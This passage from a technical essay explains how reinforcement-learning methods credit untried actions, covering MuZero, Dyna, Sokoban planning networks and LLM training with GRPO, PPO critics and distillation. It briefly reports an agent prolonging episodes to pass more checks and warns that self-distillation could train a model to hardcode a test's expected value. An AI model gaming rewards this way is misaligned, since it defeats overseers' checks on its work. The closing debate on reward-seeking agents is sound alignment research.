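The last term only keeps the weights small. The first term trains the value toward the actual outcome, a Monte Carlo target that depends on the moves the program played. The middle term trains the policy. If each move has its own score, this term changes that score by the step size times σ(a) − π(a). The move the program played does not appear in this expression, and the difference is not multiplied by π(a), the factor that kept updates to rare actions small under the policy gradient.

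A move can still be too rare for the search to consider it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the selection rule for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. Each simulation takes the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{Q}(a) + k\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where Q̄ is the move's average value in the search so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, n(a) is the number of simulations that tried it, and N is the total. The factor k starts at 1.25 and hardly grows over 800 simulations.

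Suppose the program searches from C with a correct simulator in which z gives a reward of 20, and the policy gives x, y and z its earlier probabilities of 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001. The search then runs about 32 simulations on x, 768 on y and none on z, because z's bonus is too small to outweigh y's known value. It would first try z after about 100,000 simulations. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities to prevent this. If the noise raises z to 0.05 and lowers x to 0.85, the search first tries z after about 250 simulations and runs most of the remaining ones on z. The final shares of simulations are roughly 0.04 for x, 0.30 for y and 0.66 for z.

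The scores of x, y and z then move by −0.86, +0.20 and +0.66 times the step size, even if the program goes on to play y. The score of z moves more than three times as far as that of y, whereas under the all-actions gradient it moved about one forty-seventh as far. So training can strongly favour a move the program has never played, provided the search has simulated it.

AlphaZero's search depends on its critic, because most simulations stop before the game ends and use V to estimate the outcome. If V is wrong about an unfamiliar position, the error affects the share of simulations each move receives, and so affects the policy, which is trained to match those shares.

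### When the program has to learn the model

AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, but MuZero learns its model from experience. One part of its network turns the observations into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. A third outputs move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search uses these predictions instead of a simulator.

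MuZero trains its network by running the model forward for five steps along a stretch of recorded play, using the actions the agent actually took. At each step, it trains the predicted rewards toward the observed ones and the move probabilities toward each move's share of the search visits. In the Atari experiments, the value target adds up ten observed rewards and then adds the search's value estimate, so it is an n-step return like those described earlier.

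The policy's target therefore covers actions the agent did not take, unlike the model's reward target. If the agent never takes z at C, no observed reward corrects the model's prediction for z, so that prediction is a guess, as a critic's would be. If the guess is high and the search tries z, training moves the policy toward z regardless of its actual reward. AlphaZero avoids this problem because its search uses the rules of the game, which give the result of every legal move.

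MuZero's failure in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, fits this limit. It scored 0 in the standard test, while R2D2, which learns by Q-learning without a model, scored 2,061. A model that has never been trained on a reward gives a search little information about which actions are rewarded. However, MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 Atari games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, while keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. On Ms. Pac-Man, the Q-learning version learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. They conjecture that search gives a stronger learning signal than Q-learning's targets, though they made this comparison on only one game. The fully trained MuZero also played Atari well when it chose moves from the policy alone. By then, the policy had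 learned much of what the search had found, so search during training may still shape the behaviour of a system that doesn't search when it acts.

A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old recorded positions again with the latest network. It uses the action shares from the new search as the policy target in 80 percent of updates. A single old visit to C can therefore push the policy toward an action that neither the agent nor the original search preferred. With 200 million frames of experience per game, the variant reached a median score of 731 percent of human level, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier agent in the comparison.

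### Dyna: training values on simulated steps

A model can also supply extra training data to an ordinary learning rule. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* presents Dyna, which alternates between real and simulated steps. After a real step, it updates the model and the values. For a simulated step, it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the result, and updates the values with the same rule. In Dyna-Q, that rule is Q-learning.

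Dyna simulates single steps, never a whole route. Each simulated step passes value back by one state, and many such steps together have the same effect as a deep search. Sutton tested a version with an actor on a small maze with a reward only at the goal. Without simulated steps, the system learned about one more step of the route on each trip to the goal. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. The simulation takes place during learning, and the system does no planning between perceiving a state and acting in it, according to the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*.

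Sutton's Dyna-Q systems modelled actions the agent had never tried as giving a reward of 0 and leaving the state unchanged. In the example, z would then leave the agent at C with y still available, so z's value would be 0.9 × 10 = 9, compared with 10 for y. One version, Dyna-Q+, gave each action a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried it. If we ignore the bonuses for the other actions, a bonus above 1 makes z's value higher than y's, and simulated steps carry the higher value back to A. This preference for z, like one produced by an optimistic starting value, does not depend on z's real reward.

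Sutton also tested the systems with an outdated model. After 3,000 steps, he opened a shortcut in the maze and left the old route open. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut. The other two systems kept planning with models that didn't include it, so their planning didn't lead them to explore for it.

### What a replay buffer can and cannot replace

Drawing the row "A, right, 0, C" from a replay buffer produces the same update as querying a correct model for the result of going right at A. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) concludes that replay is equivalent to a perfect model if the algorithm uses the model only to regenerate recorded experience. *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay* (Vanseijen and Sutton, 2015) proves that, in a narrower setting, a model-based method for evaluating a policy and a model-free method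 with replay can produce exactly the same sequence of value estimates.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that proofs of this equivalence cover linear value estimates for a fixed policy and do not extend straightforwardly to neural networks or to learning which actions to take. Comparing replay to planning is therefore useful for a deep Q-network, but no theorem guarantees that the two are equivalent there.

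A buffer also has no row for z at C, and no rows for a new state that resembles C. A model predicts an outcome in both cases. *Organizing Experience*, by Pan, Zaheer and colleagues, likewise emphasises this flexibility, which lets an agent plan from a state it has never visited. This matters in large environments, where the current state is rarely in the buffer.

The harm from a model's wrong prediction depends on how the agent uses it. Van Hasselt and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a nonexistent shortcut. If the agent uses the model only to choose actions, it tries the shortcut and collects data that correct the mistake. If the algorithm instead trains its values on the imagined step, the mistake goes directly into the values.

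Simulated steps can make the values grow without limit, through the same kind of feedback as in the straight-line critic. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that this can happen when the model leads to states that training rarely or never samples, because the values of those states change only through generalisation. For linear value estimates, they prove that TD learning on uniformly replayed full episodes does not diverge in this way.

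In a 2019 comparison on 26 Atari games, each agent had only 100,000 interactions per game. A Q-learning agent with replay beat SimPLe, which trained its policy entirely on steps from a learned model, in 17 of the games. The comparison covered only two systems and is little evidence about newer models, but it shows that an algorithm reusing only recorded steps can compete with one that learns from a model.

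### The revaluation test

Changing a reward after training shows where an agent's lookahead is stored. Psychologists run a similar test on animals by making a food less attractive after an animal has learned how to get it, then observing whether the animal still goes for it.

Suppose training on the example has converged to stored values of 10 for y at C, 9 for going right at A and 1 for going left. The reward for y then changes to −10. If we leave z out, the agent can now get at most 0 by going right, so it should go left.

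A planner that receives the new reward simulates both routes and goes left at once, provided it searches far enough. If it looks only one step ahead and relies on the stored value of C, which is still 10, it again calculates 9 and goes right.

An agent with a table of action values keeps its value of 9 for going right at A after the new reward is announced, because the table changes only when the agent learns from experience. If every episode starts at A, the step size is 0.1 and the agent has no replay buffer, it goes right 25 times before the entry for going right at A falls below 1. It takes y on the first seven of those trips, until the entry for y drops below 0. The entry at A falls more slowly because it depends on the value of C.

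Replay can correct the choice at A without another visit there. Suppose all new episodes start at B. Seven trials of y at C again bring the entry for y below 0, so the highest entry at C is now the 0 for x. The old row "A, right, 0, C" is still correct, since going right still leads to C and gives no reward. Replaying it now gives a target of 0.9 × 0 = 0. After 21 replays, the entry for going right is below 1, and further replays bring it down to 0.

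This assumes that the old row in which y gave a reward of 10 has left the buffer. Otherwise the entry for y settles at the average of the old and new rewards, and the agent switches to left only if more than four ninths of the rows for y are new. An agent with a separate actor takes even longer to switch, because the actor's probabilities change only when training updates them.

An observer who sees the agent switch to going left without returning to A therefore can't tell whether it searched or replayed. If the experimenter stops all training before changing the reward, a planner can still respond to the change, but an agent that relies on a fixed table of values can't.

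### Planning that a network learns to do internally

Some networks can respond to a change after training has stopped, although neither their training rule nor their designers gave them a search. The simplest setting for testing this is a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers, one of which pays more. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network with no inputs and no memory until it nearly always pulls the left lever. If we then freeze the weights and swap the payoffs, the network keeps pulling left because it has no way to detect the swap.

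Suppose the same rule trains a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network receives its last action and reward as inputs, and the levers swap reward rates at random times during training. It can learn to change levers after a few failures, and it still does so when its weights are frozen, because its internal state tracks which lever has been giving rewards. If the better lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time, the other does so 20 percent of the time, and the rates swap after 1 percent of pulls, the ideal strategy after a long run of successes is to switch after three failures in a row.

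The training rule reinforced only pulls that occurred, but this taught the network a procedure for responding to rewards. The writer Gwern Branwen has used cases like this to argue against alignment researcher Alex Turner's claim that trained agents don't optimise reward. The procedure depends on what the network encountered in training, so if the levers had never swapped, it would not have learned to switch.

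A learned procedure can also lead to actions that no critic has favoured. Suppose a network trains on many versions of the three-state example, with the rewards for x, y and z as inputs. It could learn to work out the best route and then follow it in a version it had not trained on, even though no agent had taken those actions there.

The best-studied setting for learned planning is the puzzle Sokoban, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues simplified for their box tasks. In the original, the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so a wrong move can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban using an actor-critic method with no model and no search. The critic served as a baseline, and the actor's update had the same form as Williams's rule. The network ran its recurrent layers several times before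 each move, which allowed it to do more computation.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, looking for an agent that copes with new situations, learns from little data and does better with more time to compute. Their network solved 99 percent of test levels, compared with 96 percent for a large network without recurrence, and solved considerably more levels when it had extra time at the start. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the network as a rival to MuZero on Sokoban. But good performance doesn't show what happens inside the network, since a large set of learned rules of thumb might produce similar behaviour.

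Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, therefore examined the internal activity of a network of the same design. They trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict from this activity which way each box would move. The predictions were over 90 percent accurate up to 50 steps ahead. To check that the network used this information, they altered its activity so that the probe indicated a different direction. The agent then pushed the box that way in 49 percent of cases on average. The figure rose to about 83 percent when they counted a success in any alternative direction that did not immediately make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also found in simple hand-made levels that altering the represented plan changed the agent's behaviour.

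The represented plan became longer and more accurate as the network had more time to compute. The agent sometimes walked in circles before making a move it could not undo, and its plan changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times.

This is good evidence that the network forms a plan and acts on it, but a network can form a plan without searching as AlphaZero does. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They found signs that the network revised its plan, but no sign that it held several plans at once or assigned each a value. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't correlate with the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense and may instead improve a single plan step by step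 using learned rules of thumb.

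## What language-model training does

When the agent is a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the next state is unpredictable only when it depends on an outside tool. The reward usually comes once, at the end, when a program checks the final answer or runs tests on the code.

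Once two answers differ by a token, they never again reach a shared state like C, because each state includes all the earlier text. Stitching therefore depends on how the network generalises.

### Comparing answers within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives every token in answer i the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

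where r̄ and σ_r are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. According to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the open-source community largely abandoned critics after the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO.

If every answer in a group scores 0, every advantage is 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the rewards then produce no update, and that only a penalty for moving away from a reference model, if the developer uses one, can still change the policy. The same happens if every answer is right. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that GRPO learns only from prompts that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

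Suppose a model uses a rewarded trick with probability 0.001. The chance that the trick appears at least once in 64 answers is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6 percent. If it appears once and the other 63 answers fail, GRPO gives the successful answer an advantage of √63, or about 7.9, and each failed answer about −0.13. GRPO therefore reinforces a first success strongly, whereas Dr. GRPO would give it an advantage of only 0.98.

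At about 6 percent per group, the trick would appear in about 620 of 10,000 groups over a training run. A behaviour with a probability of one in a billion would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in any of them. Training on other prompts can make either behaviour more likely, because the model uses the same weights for all prompts.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies for groups of answers that all receive the same reward. DAPO resamples such groups, and GRESO is meant to predict and skip them. RL-ZVP computes advantages from the model's uncertainty at each token, so it can update the policy even when every answer fails. But that uncertainty doesn't show which of the answers the model didn't write would have earned a reward.

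Developers can also reward partial success. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 122-billion-parameter model that Tencent researchers trained to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. In their first run, they rewarded only complete solutions, and the trained model never outperformed the one they started from. They then set the reward for each answer to the number of the task's checks it passed, divided by 20. This lets training build toward a full solution from partial ones the agent produces, without any estimate of untried behaviour. In experiments with a smaller model, however, the agent began to prolong its episodes to pass more checks.

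### A critic that credits an unwritten ending

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) usually trains a critic that estimates V, the expected final reward, after each token. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, V is the chance of success. PPO combines the TD errors that follow a token into an advantage, using generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

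Language-model training commonly sets γ to 1. The parameter λ works as it does in the λ-return. At λ = 1 the advantage uses the observed outcome, and at λ = 0 it uses only the critic's estimate after the next token.

Suppose a reasoning step raises the critic's estimate from 0.3 to 0.8. The estimate stays at 0.8 until the end, when the answer turns out to be wrong. The TD errors are +0.5 at the step and −0.8 at the end, and if the end comes k tokens later, the step's advantage is

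$$\hat{A} = 0.5 - 0.8\,\lambda^k$$

With λ = 1 this is −0.3, so training makes the step less likely. With λ = 0 it is +0.5, so training makes the step more likely even though the answer containing it failed. The critic credits the step with a successful continuation that the model never wrote. This implicit lookahead applies only to steps the model did write, since V doesn't compare tokens.

Values of λ close to 1 can still produce this effect in a long answer. At λ = 0.95, the advantage becomes positive if the failure comes ten or more tokens after the step. Developers therefore often use length-adaptive GAE, which sets

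$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

for an answer of H tokens. The final outcome then keeps a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the advantage of the first step, however long the answer is.

### Which settings developers use

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) proposed VC-PPO, a method that uses separate values of λ for the critic's target and the actor's advantage. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since expanded to cover later methods), VC-PPO uses 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the actor. Its successor, VAPO, made the actor's λ depend on the length of the answer.

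Critics have returned to large training runs since then. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a critic-based method that helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. SAO needs only one answer per prompt, so training doesn't have to wait for the slowest answer in a group. A smaller model trained with SAO solved 29.8 percent of the coding tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 27.0 percent when trained with GRPO and the same stabilising change. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) presents another single-answer method, BPCO.

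The table gives the settings for these methods and the advantage they assign to the example step, assuming the step comes at the start of a long answer. It leaves out any later rescaling of advantages.

| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the actor | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 1 | −0.30 |
| SAO | 1 | Length-adaptive, α = 1.5 | +0.09 |
| BPCO | 1 | Length-adaptive, α = 0.4 | +0.43 |
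| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | +0.50 |

These systems would therefore treat the same failed answer differently, although they all use a critic. The result also depends on when the critic's estimate reflects the failure. If the estimate fell to 0 halfway through the answer, SAO's advantage for the step would be −0.07.

All four train the critic with λ = 1, so its target after every token is the answer's final reward (a Monte Carlo target). *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that scores fell on all four of its measures when the critic and actor shared one λ, with the largest drop from 41.9 to 29.4. Qi and colleagues also found training more stable when the critic learned from the final reward than from targets that included its own earlier estimates.

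A critic trained in this way can estimate 0.8 for a new text because similar texts led to correct answers. If no answer to any prompt had earned a reward, all its targets would be 0, and it would learn to predict 0 for the texts it was trained on. The critic can give a high value to an ending the model has never written, but only because of rewards elsewhere in its training or the way its network generalises.

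Developers can give the critic information that the policy doesn't have. Wei and colleagues gave their critic a reference solution for mathematics problems and the grading tests for terminal tasks. Such a critic could raise its estimate when an answer begins to resemble a solution the model has never completed. With λ = 1, the higher estimate would only change the baseline, but with a lower λ it could give a failed attempt positive credit for getting closer to that solution.

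Training with a critic also doesn't need a group of answers with mixed results, as GRPO does. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.3 and the single sampled answer fails, the advantage at λ = 1 is −0.3. As with any state-value baseline, this makes that answer less likely without favouring a particular alternative.

### How accurate the critics are

The example assumed that the critic could identify a good step, but early tests suggested that critics often could not. *VinePPO* (2024) found that PPO's value network was barely better than chance at ranking possible next steps in mathematical reasoning. It replaced the critic by having the model write several continuations from each intermediate point and averaging their rewards, which gave better results than PPO. This method is possible because a program can restart a model from any text it has written, but it requires more computation during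 training, and the credit comes from continuations the model actually wrote.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, used such continuations to check critics throughout training. The model's actual chance of success often changed sharply within an answer, while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. The critic's estimates still separated successful answers from failed ones fairly well, but they did not reflect which steps made the difference. The researchers call this pattern value flattening.

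Part of their explanation concerns the critic's loss. If every token in an answer has the same target R, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-R)^2 = (\bar{v}-R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t-\bar{v})^2$$

where v_t is the estimate at token t and v̄ is the average estimate. The second part penalises any variation within the answer. For a failed answer, predicting 0.3 in the first half and 0.8 in the second gives a loss of 0.365, while predicting 0.55 throughout gives 0.3025. With enough continuations of every text, the loss would still be lowest at the true chances of success, so this penalty alone doesn't force a critic to be flat. But training rarely repeats a long text exactly. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, whose texts are almost identical, produce very similar updates.

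Training the critic at only three widely spaced positions per answer reduced its error by 36, 11 and 21 percent at three points in the answer, and improved the trained model. If a critic's estimates are nearly flat across an answer, they hardly rise at the good step, so the critic produces little implicit lookahead at any λ.

Explained variance, the measure that developers most often report, can miss this problem. It is 1 if the critic predicts its targets perfectly and 0 if it does no better than a constant. T1's critic, which had trained on other tasks beforehand, reached between 0.71 and 0.86, while an untrained one started at −33.6. But a critic can score well by separating easy tasks from hard ones, even if its estimates barely change within an answer. Qi and colleagues showed that when the target contains the critic's own estimates, explained variance can approach 1 while training remains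 unstable. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the measure also depends on how much the rewards vary, so a higher value under another policy doesn't prove that the critic has improved.

Critics can also predict values that no answer could earn. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the reward was always 0 or 1, but a standard critic predicted values outside that range. Restricting its output to the range from 0 to 1 stabilised training. *EasyPPO* (2026) identifies two other causes of critic instability, which are the handling of answers that run past the length limit and rewards that are much noisier for some prompts than for others.

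*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes an experiment in which a critic's estimates were the only reward. The experimenters took the critic from an ordinary PPO run on mathematics, froze it, and used it to train a model. With the estimate as a continuous reward, the model at first did better than one trained on real rewards, but then lost the gain. When they rounded the estimate to right or wrong, the model matched ordinary PPO at a limit of 5,120 tokens. The critic could also score unfinished answers about as accurately as finished ones, so a system can train on partial answers without completing them.

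Developers have a reason to use critics despite these errors, because critics can reduce the number of samples needed. Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models. PPO usually did better when each update used few answers. On terminal tasks, it matched GRPO with about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours instead of 342), though each setting was run only once. With large batches, GRPO performed as well as PPO and used less compute.

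Strong bootstrapping was the least successful choice at large batch sizes. With α = 0.1, which gives the final outcome almost no weight in the first step's advantage, PPO fell behind GRPO in six of seven settings. Sampling more answers reduces the random error in an update but doesn't correct a critic's systematic errors. On the simulated control tasks, lightly bootstrapped PPO scored almost the same as PPO with λ = 1. These results give developers little reason to choose settings with the strongest implicit lookahead unless samples are scarce.

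### Action values for tokens and agent actions

Unlike V, a learned Q-function can assign a value to a token the model didn't write. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) applied such a function to stored text. Its method, ILQL, extends implicit Q-learning, so its value targets rely on recorded tokens. During generation, ILQL uses the learned values to adjust the probabilities of a model of the recorded behaviour. It also includes a conservative penalty like CQL's, which lowers the estimates for tokens without data.

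*Digi-Q* (2025) learns action values for an agent that operates an Android phone, where an action may be a tap or a piece of typed text. It draws several possible actions from the policy, ranks them by their learned values, and trains the policy toward the best. The policy can therefore learn to favour an action the agent has never taken, but only if that action is drawn. An action with a probability of 0.001 appears in a draw of 16 less than 2 percent of the time, though the algorithm can draw again at each stored state. An earlier system, DigiRL, used state values and estimated advantages only for actions the agent had taken. *Digi-Q* reports that its learned values helped the agent combine parts of imperfect episodes into better behaviour.

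Many methods for language models also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model. The maximum in the Q-learning target then becomes a softer version:

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model at C gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and their estimated values are 0, 10 and 20. With β = 10, V is 1.64 and the best policy gives z a probability of only 0.006. With β = 1, V is 13.1 and z gets 0.995. The same estimate for an untried action can therefore matter very little or determine almost everything, depending on β.

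*Q♯* (2025) trains a value-based method with such a penalty and proves that it converges to the optimal policy under mild assumptions. On mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than earlier value-based methods and stayed closer to the reference model.

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) takes a different approach, in which the language model's own outputs serve as action values and no separate critic is needed. At each token, a residual measures how far the current value is from the reward plus the next value. The method adds the residuals over the whole answer before squaring. The values of intermediate texts then cancel, leaving

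$$V(s_1) + \beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)} - r$$

where s₁ is the prompt and r the final reward. Training tries to make this sum zero. If V(s₁) is 0.3 and the answer fails, the sum of logarithms has to fall to −0.3/β, which makes the answer less likely. The method comes from Q-learning's equations, but its target is the observed outcome, so it doesn't credit a step with an unwritten ending as PPO does at λ = 0. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) has since applied it to arithmetic, using one answer per prompt.

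The reports on T1, SAO and GLM-5 describe policy-gradient training and distillation, with no learned Q-function over tokens. These are open models, and companies with closed models may train differently. One reason may be that once two answers differ, they never reach the same state again, so Q-learning has fewer chances to stitch parts of them together. Another may be that a model can generate many new answers, which reduces the benefit of reusing old ones.

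Overestimation is another likely problem. If ten tokens are equally good and the errors in their estimated values are spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, the highest estimate is too high by 0.0008 on average, according to Thrun and Schwartz's formula. Without discounting, this could add up to about 0.8 over an answer of 1,000 tokens, where the largest possible reward is 1. The overestimate would be much smaller for agents that take a few dozen whole actions, such as those that operate a phone.

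### Gradients through a reward model

Some training methods can favour unsampled outputs without learning action values. If a neural network computes the reward and the output is made of continuous numbers, an algorithm can calculate how the reward would change with each number and adjust the generator to increase the reward. DRaFT, a 2023 method, does this for image generators. Like the deterministic policy gradient, it follows a slope toward outputs that the generator has not yet produced.

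Text has no such slope, because there is no token a small step from "yes" towards "no". Researchers get around this by averaging the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and giving the result to the reward model.

In the example at C, let the tokens x, y and z have the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and let the reward model return ten times its input. The mixture is 0.102 and its reward is 1.02. Differentiating this reward with respect to the three scores gives −0.917, +0.898 and +0.019, the same as the all-actions update from earlier. The update raises z's score although the model never wrote z, but the increase is small because it is scaled by π(z). With a nonlinear reward model, the gradient can also be misleading, because no real text corresponds to the mixture.

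*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) addresses this mismatch in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in a text instead of writing from left to right. It uses the reward model's gradient to adjust the probabilities at those positions. According to the paper, earlier methods either gave the reward model unrealistic inputs or calculated gradients that didn't match the tokens chosen. The method steers text generation, so it is not evidence that developers train their models this way. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 training method by Zheng and others that replaces reinforcement learning with backpropagation through the whole generation process and reportedly gets better results.

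A test that runs code and returns 1 or 0 has no gradient, so the approach is limited to tasks where a neural network supplies the reward. That network's errors on texts unlike its training data then affect the update.

### Learning from a teacher's whole distribution

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that in on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token. The teacher's probabilities cover every token in the vocabulary, including those the student didn't write.

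Some systems use only the score for the written token. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier model in GLM-5.2's family, describes a final training stage that does this. The stage replaces GRPO's advantage with the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The teachers are versions of the model from earlier stages, used to recover skills that later training had weakened. One answer per prompt is enough, because each answer is compared with the teacher instead of with other answers.

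DeepSeek-V4 uses the teacher's scores for the full vocabulary. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek does this because estimates based on single tokens can be noisy and make training unstable. Using the full vocabulary requires considerable engineering, including special software to compare the teacher and student across all tokens.

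The effect on an unwritten token also depends on the measure of difference between student and teacher. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio of two sets of probabilities. Forward KL uses the teacher's probabilities as weights, and reverse KL uses the student's. Suppose the student at C has its usual probabilities of 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and a teacher gives x, y and z probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The scores then change as follows, before multiplying by the step size:

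| Training signal at C | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written token only, student wrote y | −0.988 | +0.989 | −0.001 |
| Full vocabulary, reverse KL | −0.304 | +0.296 | +0.008 |
| Full vocabulary, forward KL | −0.799 | +0.200 | +0.599 |

Forward KL changes each action's score in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's, so it gives z a large increase immediately, as AlphaZero's search targets did. Under reverse KL, the change is still multiplied by π(a), the student's probability of the action, so z's score moves slowly. On-policy distillation usually uses reverse KL, so computing the loss over the full vocabulary doesn't by itself make rare tokens common quickly.

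*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student sees only the task, while the teacher also sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message. Suppose the student writes a Python program that calls "add" on a list, and the program fails because lists have no such method. Given the error message, the teacher is likely to prefer "append" at that position. Training can then make the student more likely to write "append" there, even if it has never done so and no program has earned a reward.

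This gives a learning signal when every sampled answer is wrong and GRPO has none. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) cites such cases as a reason to learn from feedback in words. If the environment returns only a score, Hübotter and colleagues show the teacher a successful answer to the same task, so this version still needs one success.

*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) explains that the gradient of this loss has the form of a policy gradient with an advantage for every token in the vocabulary. To save time, developers compute the loss only over the most probable tokens, so a very improbable token may receive no score of its own. They also use a slightly older copy of the model as the teacher to keep training stable.

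In a related method, the model writes a complete second attempt after receiving feedback. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains the model to produce such improved answers at the first attempt. The rewarded behaviour occurs before training strengthens it, but only with feedback in the prompt, so a developer who looked only at first attempts would not anticipate it.

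The teacher's preference for a token the student hasn't written is a prediction, like a critic's estimate for z. It may be well founded, because the model has already learned a lot about programming and the feedback adds information about the task. But the reward can't test the prediction until the student writes the token. If an error message reveals the value that a test expects, the teacher may favour either a general correction to the program or writing that value directly into the code, and self-distillation would train the student toward whichever one the teacher favours.

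## Does the credit go to reward itself or to what accompanies it?

A high value for an action, or a teacher's preference for a token, changes what an agent does but doesn't determine what the agent is after. Suppose training on the three-state example produces an agent that goes right at A and takes y. It may have learned to seek y, something that y brings about, or a 10 in its reward signal. All three goals lead to the same behaviour unless y stops giving a reward of 10 or the agent finds another way to get one. Alignment researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which kind of agent reinforcement learning tends to produce, and about whether a critic makes any difference.

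### Turner's argument

In a 2022 essay, Alex Turner defined a reward optimiser as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. His example is someone who would rather have the brain's reward for eating pizza than the pizza. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward or planning to get it.

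Turner argued that training doesn't generally produce agents that seek reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. On Turner's account, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part in the action, so the press doesn't strengthen them. If the robot later learns what the button does, its training won't have given it a motive to press the button.

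He considered two reasons for expecting the opposite. One is the convergence theorems, which guarantee that some algorithms find the policy with the highest return. If a drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, a converged table of values would send the agent there. But the theorems require the agent to keep trying every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. If the agent never tries the drug, the algorithm has no data about it to learn from. This argument works well for a source of reward that has left no trace in the data, like state D, but it doesn't cover untried routes, which Q-learning can value from their separate steps.

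The other reason is that training selects for whatever gets high reward, which might seem bound to produce agents that want reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes with it. If the agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

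In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He has also said that this limit applies only to the essay's analysis, and that he expects the lesson to hold more widely.

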